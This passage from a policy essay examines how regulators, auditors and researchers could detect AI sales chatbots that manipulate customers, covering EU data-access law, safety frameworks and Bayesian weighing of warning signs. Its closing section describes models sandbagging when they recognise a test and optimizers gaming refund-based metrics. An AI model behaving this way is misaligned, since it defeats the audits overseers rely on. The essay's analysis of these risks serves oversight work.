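Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for data that platforms don't publish. If the regulator in the platform's home country approves, it sends the platform a formal request for the data. That country is usually Ireland, whose regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then under the strictest rules, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

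According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure and promise to publish their results free of charge. These conditions rule out Haus and most other measurement firms.

Researchers could obtain holdout results only for research on systemic risks in the EU and on how platforms reduce them. Peers lists harm to public health, minors, mental well-being, elections and human rights among those risks, and the rights the Act names include consumer protection. A study of whether supplement ads make people distrust doctors would fit easily, but researchers would need a stronger argument to study whether shoe ads sell more shoes per person.

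Access also depends on the type of data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of data researchers may request, including the content each person saw, data on ad targeting, and the results of A/B tests on new features before launch. Holdout tests of ads are not among the examples, but the list is open-ended, so they are not excluded. The closest match to the examples would be a holdout test that Meta ran on a new ranking system before launching it. A Lift test for a particular advertiser is a harder case, because it also contains that advertiser's sales figures.

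The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes to the request. Article 40, in Prighter's copy, allows this if the platform does not have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The platform must also propose another way to meet the request. The European Commission's regulation adds that commercial considerations should not automatically justify a refusal, though they can justify tighter conditions, such as requiring the researcher to analyse the data inside a secure system without taking a copy. On paper, then, a platform can't keep holdout results from researchers just by calling them a trade secret, but it can truthfully answer that it has no data on later beliefs.

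The regulator has 80 working days to decide on a researcher's application for a platform's data and can extend that period. If the platform objects and the dispute goes to mediation, the deadlines add up to nearly eight months before the researcher sees any data.

No request had got that far by the autumn of 2026. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May, some of them about advertising transparency, and were still assessing them. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference in September that regulators had not yet approved any. In *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, the Irish law firm Matheson expected the first formal request before long. Nobody therefore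 knows how a platform would respond to a request for holdout results, or how a regulator would rule on its objections.

Under a separate provision of Article 40, researchers can apply directly to a platform for data that are already public, such as posts. The Commission has fined X partly over researchers' access to public data, and in July 2026 it accepted X's compliance plan and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026).

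Researchers also have to guess what to ask for. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but Bruns reports that these are still superficial. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that because the Act never defines "data", platforms can narrow the word to mean aggregated datasets they have already prepared. A platform that took this view might offer total conversions by campaign, which researchers could not use to compare randomly assigned groups.

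### What regulators and auditors can demand

The European Commission has stronger powers than any researcher. Under the Act (Council of the EU, 2022), it can demand information, inspect a company's premises, and order the company to provide access to its databases and algorithms and explain them. It can order a company to keep documents and can bring in outside experts. A company that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine of up to 1% of its yearly turnover, and one that breaks the Act's main rules risks up to 6%.

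With these powers, the Commission could obtain every holdout test a large platform has run in Europe. But it may use the powers only to supervise compliance with the Act, so it would first need to connect persuasive advertising with one of the Act's duties. The powers mainly cover existing information, and the Act does not expressly allow the Commission to order a new experiment. A company under investigation could offer to run one, and the Commission could then make that promise binding.

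The Act also requires large platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit. Auditors can disagree with the companies that pay them. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI Consulting rejected Pornhub's reasons for refusing site-wide age checks and rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. But Scott and Jahangir caution that the risk assessments and audits compare companies with the risks named in the Act and don't establish whether users are safe. Their review follows four topics through the reports: guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, risks from generative AI, and scams. An auditor has little reason to examine whether ads are becoming more persuasive unless the company or a regulator has already named that as a risk.

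The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can order companies to report on their business practices under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. The FTC could use this power to ask Meta, Google and Amazon for the lift per person in every holdout test since 2019, including unpublished tests.

Such studies can take years. In December 2020, the FTC ordered nine social media and video companies to explain how they collected personal data and used it for advertising. It published its report in September 2024. By then, Meta had tested AdLlama on tens of thousands of advertisers. In September 2025, the FTC sent orders to seven companies with companion chatbots, asking among other things how they make money from users' engagement and how they test for harm.

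The FTC can't publish the trade secrets it collects, but it can publish combined results. It also needs approval from the White House budget office to ask ten or more companies the same questions, which encourages it to keep its studies small. Like the European Commission, it can more easily demand the results of past experiments than get a company to run a new one.

### Measuring from outside

Researchers can sometimes work without the platform's records by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that copies the ads they see and to answer questions about themselves. This links each ad to the person who saw it, which an ad library does not do. Paying 10,000 volunteers $50 each would cost $500,000, and the data could show whether people with money trouble see more loan ads, or see loan ads with different wording. The data couldn't show whether the ads worked, because nobody assigned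 the ads at random. Extensions also miss most of what people see in phone apps, and volunteers may differ from other users.

Platforms can obstruct these projects as well. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University who were collecting political ads from volunteers. The company said it had to protect users' privacy under an earlier agreement with the FTC. An FTC official replied that the agreement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for research in the public interest.

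Randomized ad blocking comes closest to a full row without the platform's help. Researchers could hide all supplement ads from a random half of the volunteers, collect everyone's receipts with their permission, and survey both halves some months later. At $50 a person, a survey that can detect a rise from 30% to 32% in agreement with a statement would cost about $820,000. Detecting 8 extra purchases per 10,000 people would take half a million volunteers and cost about $25 million. The method is better suited to measuring effects on beliefs than on sales of a single product.

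Ad blockers work poorly inside phone apps and can't remove a sales pitch from a chatbot's answer. Volunteers may also notice that the ads are gone. Because the comparison is between ads and no ads, it can't show whether a larger effect comes from better messages or better delivery.

Test accounts cost far less and work well for finding manipulation of individuals. A researcher can use them to run the matched-customer test on a live sales chatbot. If mentioning money trouble raises the share of replies with pressure tactics from 5% to 15%, about 140 conversations with the mention and 140 without it are enough to detect the difference with 80% power. The method is weaker on social media because a new account has no history for the delivery system to use, and platforms delete accounts they recognize as fake. Since no real customers take part, the test can reveal a tactic but can't show whether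 it leads to sales.

Advertisers could pool their holdout results. Some already run tests often enough to follow a trend. The mobile game maker Product Madness worked with Meta to run 10 Lift tests each quarter across five games, according to PPC Land (2025). Forty advertisers that each tested 200,000 people per group every year could match the precision of the 40-product series described earlier. Each advertiser would lose some sales in its holdout group and would have to trust a third party with commercially sensitive figures. They would also need to register every test before it began. Even then, the pooled results would combine the effects of better persuasion and better targeting, as Haus's do.

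Whistleblowers can reveal analyses that a company ran and chose not to publish, as happened with the leaked documents on scam ads. But nobody can plan for a leak, and the documents may be a biased selection, as Meta said the scam ad documents were. The whistleblower may also lose their career.

A regulator with the legal power could order a platform to keep a permanent holdout group. Facebook has already had one, a random 0.5% of its users whom it kept free of ads for at least nine years, starting in 2013. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, some of them at Meta, surveyed 53,166 people with and without ads and asked how much they would want to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. The two groups gave similar answers. The researchers could also have asked whether people trusted doctors or considered themselves bad sleepers.

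An ad-free group of that size would have cost Meta about $315 million in the third quarter of 2026 if its members would otherwise have brought in average revenue. A holdout that removed only supplement ads would cost far less, since other ads would fill the space. The main weakness is that the platform would run the experiment and could treat the two groups differently in other ways, so an outsider would have to check how people were assigned and examine the raw data. To find out whether the messages themselves had become more persuasive, the platform would also have to keep showing older messages to some people.

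### The case for secrecy

Platforms have good reasons to keep some of this private. Records of what people bought or told a chatbot are among the most sensitive that a company holds. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, a university researcher's personality quiz gathered data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, and he passed data from it to a political consultancy. When the EU was drafting its rules on access, platforms argued that researchers would handle such data carelessly. According to Bruns's account of Weller's talk, the same platforms regularly sell the data, which weakens their argument, though the data is still just as sensitive.

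Holdout results are also trade secrets, and they often belong to the advertiser rather than the platform. A shop's Lift test reveals its sales and how much it depends on ads, which a rival could use. Keeping some results private also protects the public, because fraudsters could use a list of the messages that work best on lonely people. And if advertisers knew exactly how the delivery system predicts who will buy, some would send it false signals to get cheaper ads.

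Most of these objections apply to releasing records of individuals, messages or advertisers. A rule could instead require each platform to report once a year, for each type of product, how many holdout tests it ran, the median and range of lift per person, the purchase rate in the holdout groups, and the return rate among extra buyers. These figures would reveal little about any one advertiser if enough advertisers sold each type of product. Averages that are several months old would also do little to help anyone cheat the delivery system.

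They would reveal very little about individuals either. In a group of 250,000 people of whom 1% buy, chance alone typically moves the number of buyers about 50 above or below 2,500. The platform could add a random number to the count, typically about 10 in either direction, so that nobody could tell whether a particular person was included. This would increase the total error by only about 2%.

Meta can combine results from different advertisers. In a 2025 white paper, it pooled 307 Lift tests that 54 advertisers ran between March 2022 and November 2024, according to PPC Land. It found that the attribution rules advertisers commonly use miss a median of 31% of the conversions that Meta's ads cause, a figure that helps Meta sell ads. Meta could have used the same tests to report lift per person for each year.

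Voluntary figures can also be one-sided. Meta reported that its incremental attribution setting improved performance by an average of 46% in 37 tests between July and October 2024. Haus's less favourable result for the year beginning in July 2024 came from different advertisers and was imprecise, so both results may be accurate. But a company that can choose which tests to report can nearly always find a reassuring set. A reporting rule would therefore have to cover every test. An auditor would also have to pick some campaigns for testing at random, because otherwise the platform could avoid a bad result by not testing its most persuasive ads.

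Aggregate reporting works least well for manipulation of individuals. In the Spanish course example, 240 lonely people who get the plain summary make about 7 purchases, and 240 who get the warning about ending up alone make about 22. Adding random numbers large enough to protect individuals' privacy could easily hide that difference. A platform could solve this by combining data from many more lonely customers, but it would first have to identify them, creating a record that a manipulative seller would want. An auditor could instead read a sample of conversations inside a secure system of the kind the EU's rules describe, and publish only how often the chatbot used pressure tactics on vulnerable customers and on others. But the auditor would then see some of the most private things people tell a chatbot, without most of them knowing.

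## What combination of signs would justify action

Every sign described so far can also appear in a harmless system, so anyone deciding whether to act must judge how much one sign, or several together, should raise their estimate of the chance of danger.

### One sign, then two

Suppose an auditor thinks, before seeing any test results, that a sales optimizer has a 2% chance of being dangerous. A certain sign appears in 60% of dangerous optimizers and 10% of harmless ones. All these figures are invented. If the optimizer shows the sign, the chance that it is dangerous becomes

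(0.02 × 0.60) ÷ (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.012 ÷ 0.110 = 11%

Danger is now more than five times as likely as before, but the optimizer is still probably harmless. A second sign with the same rates, independent of the first, raises the chance to

(0.02 × 0.60²) ÷ (0.02 × 0.60² + 0.98 × 0.10²) = 0.0072 ÷ 0.0170 = 42%

The starting estimate matters as much as the signs. An auditor who began at 10% would reach 40% after one sign and 80% after two. Two careful people who began with different estimates can therefore look at the same results and disagree about whether to act.

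The absence of a sign is only weak evidence that an optimizer is safe. If the auditor looks for the first sign and doesn't find it, the chance that the optimizer is dangerous falls only from 2% to 0.9%, because 40% of dangerous optimizers don't show that sign.

### Signs with a common cause

The 42% figure is based on the assumption that, among harmless optimizers, those with the first sign are no more likely than the rest to show the second, and that the same is true among dangerous ones. But one better model can move several signs at once. When a seller switches to a stronger writing model, its ads may explain the product more clearly and fit each customer better, and people may remember them longer. Lift per person, the persuasion gain, the tailoring premium and carryover could then all rise for a harmless reason.

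Suppose that half of the harmless optimizers with the first sign also show the second, as do 80% of the dangerous ones. Each sign alone is still as common as before. The chance of danger after both signs is then

(0.02 × 0.60 × 0.80) ÷ (0.02 × 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.50) = 16%

The second sign adds 5 percentage points instead of 31. An auditor should therefore check when each sign began to rise. If they all began rising in the month the seller changed models, together they are little more evidence than a single sign.

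### Which signs separate danger from better selling

Nobody has the data to calculate how often each sign appears in dangerous and harmless optimizers. The ranking below is therefore a judgement, based on how closely each sign matches the definition of danger and how many ordinary improvements could also produce it.

| Rank | Sign | Harmless explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People who bought because of the ad regret it once they know how the seller influenced them | Dislike of advertising in general, second thoughts |
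| 2 | Pressure tactics follow customers' vulnerability, and do so more after training on sales | Sympathetic replies that mention a customer's troubles |
| 3 | Beliefs beyond the purchase are less accurate months later | Chance, when a survey asks many questions |
| 4 | New messages cause more purchases among the same people | Clearer or more useful information |
| 5 | The effect lasts after the ads stop | A good product, a habit, follow-up ads |
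| 6 | Lift per person rises | All the explanations for ranks 4 and 5, plus better delivery, lower prices and better products |

Regret after disclosure comes first because ordinary improvements should reduce it. People who understand a product better before buying it have fewer unpleasant surprises.

Targeting of vulnerable customers is also hard to explain as better selling, but it doesn't show that the targeting works. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help a user decide. There was no evidence that the extra cues made the model better at changing people's views.

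A persuasion gain ranks only fourth because good information can produce a large gain. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) traces the AI's advantage to its ability to supply more information quickly. Coached experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

The higher a sign ranks here, the harder it generally is to measure. Platforms routinely measure lift, but hardly anyone tells buyers how the seller influenced them and then asks whether they regret the purchase.

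### The most informative pairs

The most informative pair of signs is a persuasion gain and regret after disclosure. The gain shows that the messages influence the same people more strongly, and the regret shows that some buyers would not have accepted that influence had they known about it. A harmless improvement should raise persuasion and lower regret. If regret rises for only 5% of harmless optimizers with a persuasion gain, but still for 60% of dangerous ones, the chance of danger after both signs is 60%, higher than for two independent signs.

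This pair can miss a chatbot that sells by disparaging rival products, so the tester should also ask buyers factual questions about those products and check whether the answers have become less accurate.

For manipulation of individuals, the best pair of signs is that the chatbot targets vulnerable customers and that those customers have more regret than similar people. The regret shows whether the targeting works. For political risk, the best pair would be that the same training makes the chatbot more persuasive both in selling and on unrelated public questions. Both gains are worth measuring because, in DeepMind's manipulation study, the size of a model's effect in one domain was a poor guide to its size in another.

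Other pairs of signs add little evidence. A persuasion gain is a component of lift per person, so seeing both is almost the same as seeing the gain alone. The two signs must also come from the same system. Rising regret at a travel company and a persuasion gain at a shoe shop don't show that either company's optimizer is dangerous.

### Whether the warning would come in time

The case for watching commerce assumes that the signs would appear there before severe harm occurred elsewhere. The size of commercial tests supports this assumption. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro's ability to manipulate people in a study of 610 participants recruited online. If about half of people show an outcome, the smallest difference between two models that a study of that size could reliably detect is 10 to 14 percentage points, depending on how many people talked to each model. Sales tests with hundreds of thousands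 of people can detect changes of a fraction of a point, and sellers repeat them all year.

But a sales test can only measure models that sellers have. In September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If such a model were unusually good at manipulation, shops' holdout tests wouldn't show it until Google let shops use the model. The laboratory can test for manipulation before then. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, with independent outside testing.

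The strongest public evidence of superhuman persuasion also came from researchers rather than sellers, and no published series of sales tests had shown signs of it beforehand. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI was more persuasive even when the experts chose their subjects, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. In a final study, it was nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children.

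Political campaigns may also have more reason than shops to pay for a long conversation. Suppose a chat costs 5 cents to run. If it causes 2 extra purchases per 1,000 people, at $10 profit each, a shop earns 2 cents per chat, less than the chat costs. A campaign that wins one extra vote per 100 chats and values a vote at $50 gains 50 cents of value per chat. These figures are invented, and they leave out the difficulty of getting voters to talk to a campaign's chatbot. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest. Criminals have fewer scruples than shops or campaigns and don't publish their results.

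Sellers also have little reason to look for stronger persuasion while they can still win many more customers through better delivery, so flat sales figures would show only that they had not looked for it.

The better signs are also slow to appear. If a tester waits three months to ask about regret and six months to ask about beliefs, the seller may have replaced the model before the answers arrive. Commercial signs are therefore likely to lag behind what the best models can do. They may still be the first evidence of harm in ordinary use, because a laboratory that tests a new model doesn't test the version that later learns from a seller's customers.

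### Google DeepMind's threshold

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional severe harm.

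Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, calls the level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. The new version adds lower levels for weapons and for AI systems that escape control, to catch less extreme risks sooner, but it adds none for manipulation. It recommends only moderate protection against theft of a manipulative model, on the grounds that the harm would come relatively slowly and society could defend itself. Gemini 3 Pro did not come near the "alert threshold", the result that would prompt a closer look. According to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI also assesses its models for harmful manipulation.

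Google's framework gives commercial results no defined role in the decision. It relies mainly on tests of the model, but also allows for outside evaluations and "post-market monitoring", which includes information about incidents. Sales experiments could count as monitoring, but the framework doesn't mention them. It also defines misuse as harm by "threat actors", so it may not cover a shop whose chatbot learned to frighten lonely customers without anyone intending it.

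In another part of the framework, Google says it may use information about its own progress, as well as tests, to judge whether AI is speeding up AI research. It could also use results from practice to judge persuasion, because the Gemini models write ads in its AI Max product, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. A rule that persuasion gains in AI Max must be reported to the safety team would need no new law or outside access. Outsiders would still have to trust the team's interpretation of those gains. One commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the update but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

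### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each risk from low to critical. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. To stay on the list, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

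OpenAI says that persuasion does not fit these criteria and that many of its challenges need society-wide solutions. The company handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. The framework's passage on persuasion does not mention selling, though ChatGPT now carries ads.

OpenAI does not say which criteria persuasion fails. It most likely fails the last one, because most harm from persuasion would build up gradually and leave time to respond. That argument is reasonable only if someone is measuring slow changes in what people believe. Otherwise, people may notice a change only when it has become hard to reverse.

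Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out the removal of persuasion from OpenAI's framework, and quoted policy researcher Shyam Krishna saying that OpenAI appeared to be shifting its approach. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. His objection matters for commerce because training a general model on a seller's data is a form of fine-tuning. Under the framework, such a model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures if the original was below the danger level, unless there is reason to believe the new model's abilities have grown significantly.

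Persuasion is no longer a tracked category in OpenAI's framework, so no sales result can trigger safeguards under it. But OpenAI says it reviews the categories when it learns significant new information, and a well-documented pair of commercial signs could be a reason to restore persuasion.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is a legal prohibition rather than a company's promise. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the conditions as the European Commission's guidelines explain them:

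1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People then decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. That behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

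There must also be a plausible causal link between the techniques, the behaviour and the harm. The ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, so it can cover a system that learns its tactics from sales data. A separate ban covers the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability or social and economic situation. That might include customers in money trouble, but probably not the divorced man in the Spanish course example, whose case would have to meet the conditions above.

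The harm condition excludes most of what the signs would detect. Authorities consider how severe, widespread and reversible the harm is and how vulnerable the people are, but the effect on each individual must still be significant. If a bookshop chatbot steers someone to a slightly worse $7 novel, that person has hardly suffered significant harm, even if the chatbot has done the same to a million others. A chatbot that used the same methods to sell expensive loans could cause significant harm. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, notes that the guidelines also say using AI to personalize ads is not inherently manipulative.

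Commercial evidence is more relevant to this threshold than to the other two. Freshfields, another law firm, explains that the effect on behaviour need only be likely, given the circumstances and the available information. A holdout test shows directly that some people bought something they would not otherwise have bought. Regret after disclosure bears on whether the seller impaired buyers' judgement, and unpaid debts or lost savings bear on harm. But Article 5 sets no numerical threshold for any of these and does not require companies to run the tests.

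The law could even discourage companies from testing for regret. The guidelines make an exception for incidental manipulation if the company took appropriate preventive measures. A company that found widespread regret and did nothing could hardly rely on that exception, so a cautious lawyer might advise against testing.

### Responses that grow with the evidence

Waiting for proof of significant harm would waste an early warning, while banning a system after one sign would usually punish a harmless one. Cheaper responses can begin on weaker evidence. A response is worth its cost if

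chance of danger × harm it would prevent > cost of the response

The table applies this rule to three responses, again with invented figures.

| Response | Cost | Harm prevented if the optimizer is dangerous | Chance of danger needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | $50,000 | $5 million | 1% |
| Outside audit | $1 million | $10 million | 10% |
| Limits on what the system may optimize | $5 million | $10 million | 50% |

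These figures justify disclosure before any sign appears. One sign, at 11%, is just enough to justify an audit. Two independent signs, at 42%, are not enough to justify limits, but a persuasion gain together with regret after disclosure, at 60%, is enough.

The company should tell customers what the chatbot was instructed to do, because labeling the chatbot as AI did not weaken its influence in the British experiment on policy views. The company should also report the warning sign to the regulator and keep the conversations and test results for an audit.

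An outside auditor should repeat the test on new people to rule out chance, then look for a common cause, such as a change of model. The auditor should also measure the signs the company has not tested for. If the first sign was a persuasion gain, measuring regret is the most useful thing the auditor can do.

**Limits on optimization** change what the system learns from. A regulator could require loan sellers to use the same message for everyone, which would restore the protection that personalization removes. It could also forbid training on signals such as distress or the time of night, though a model may infer these signals from other cues.

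A less strict limit would subtract refunds from sales when the system scores a message. If each refund cancels two purchases, a message that causes 10 extra purchases and 5 refunds per 1,000 people scores 0. One that causes 7 extra purchases and 1 refund scores 5, so the optimizer learns to choose the second message.

Limits also have disadvantages for customers. The commuter in the Spanish course example would no longer learn that lessons take ten minutes. Limits can also lead a system to adopt new tactics, as happened with Williams and colleagues' booking assistant. The auditor should therefore test the system again after a limit takes effect, and the limit should expire if the auditor finds nothing wrong in later tests.

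### When companies know the test

Once a warning sign can trigger action, companies have a reason to improve the measured figure without reducing the danger. A seller can lower its return rate by making returns difficult. A company can train its chatbot to be gentle whenever a customer uses a sentence from the published vulnerability test. Even if no one intends to cheat, an optimizer penalized for refunds may learn to sell to people who never get around to asking for them.

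Gaming can make a sign nearly useless. Suppose 2% of optimizers are dangerous and 10% of harmless ones show the first sign. If gaming cuts the share of dangerous optimizers that show it from 60% to 15%, seeing the sign raises the chance that an optimizer is dangerous from 2% to only 3%.

Models can also behave differently when they recognize a test. OpenAI calls this sandbagging and proposes in its framework either finding a way to draw out the model's real performance or assuming a cautious upper limit for it. An auditor of sales chatbots can also compare test conversations with a random sample of real ones.

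Companies can also move the threshold. Google's framework lets the company update an alert threshold that a model has already reached, if it judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the dangerous level. That may be sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but an outsider can't tell whether Google made the change for that reason or for convenience. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it promises to announce the change and to stay more protective than the competitor.

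The best defence is to publish the sign and its threshold but keep the test secret. Companies would know that regret above a certain level brings an audit, but not which customers the auditor will survey, when, or with what questions. The auditor should change the vulnerability cues each year and count refund requests using payment records as well as the seller's own figures. At least one measure, such as a regret survey run entirely by outsiders, should never be available for training.
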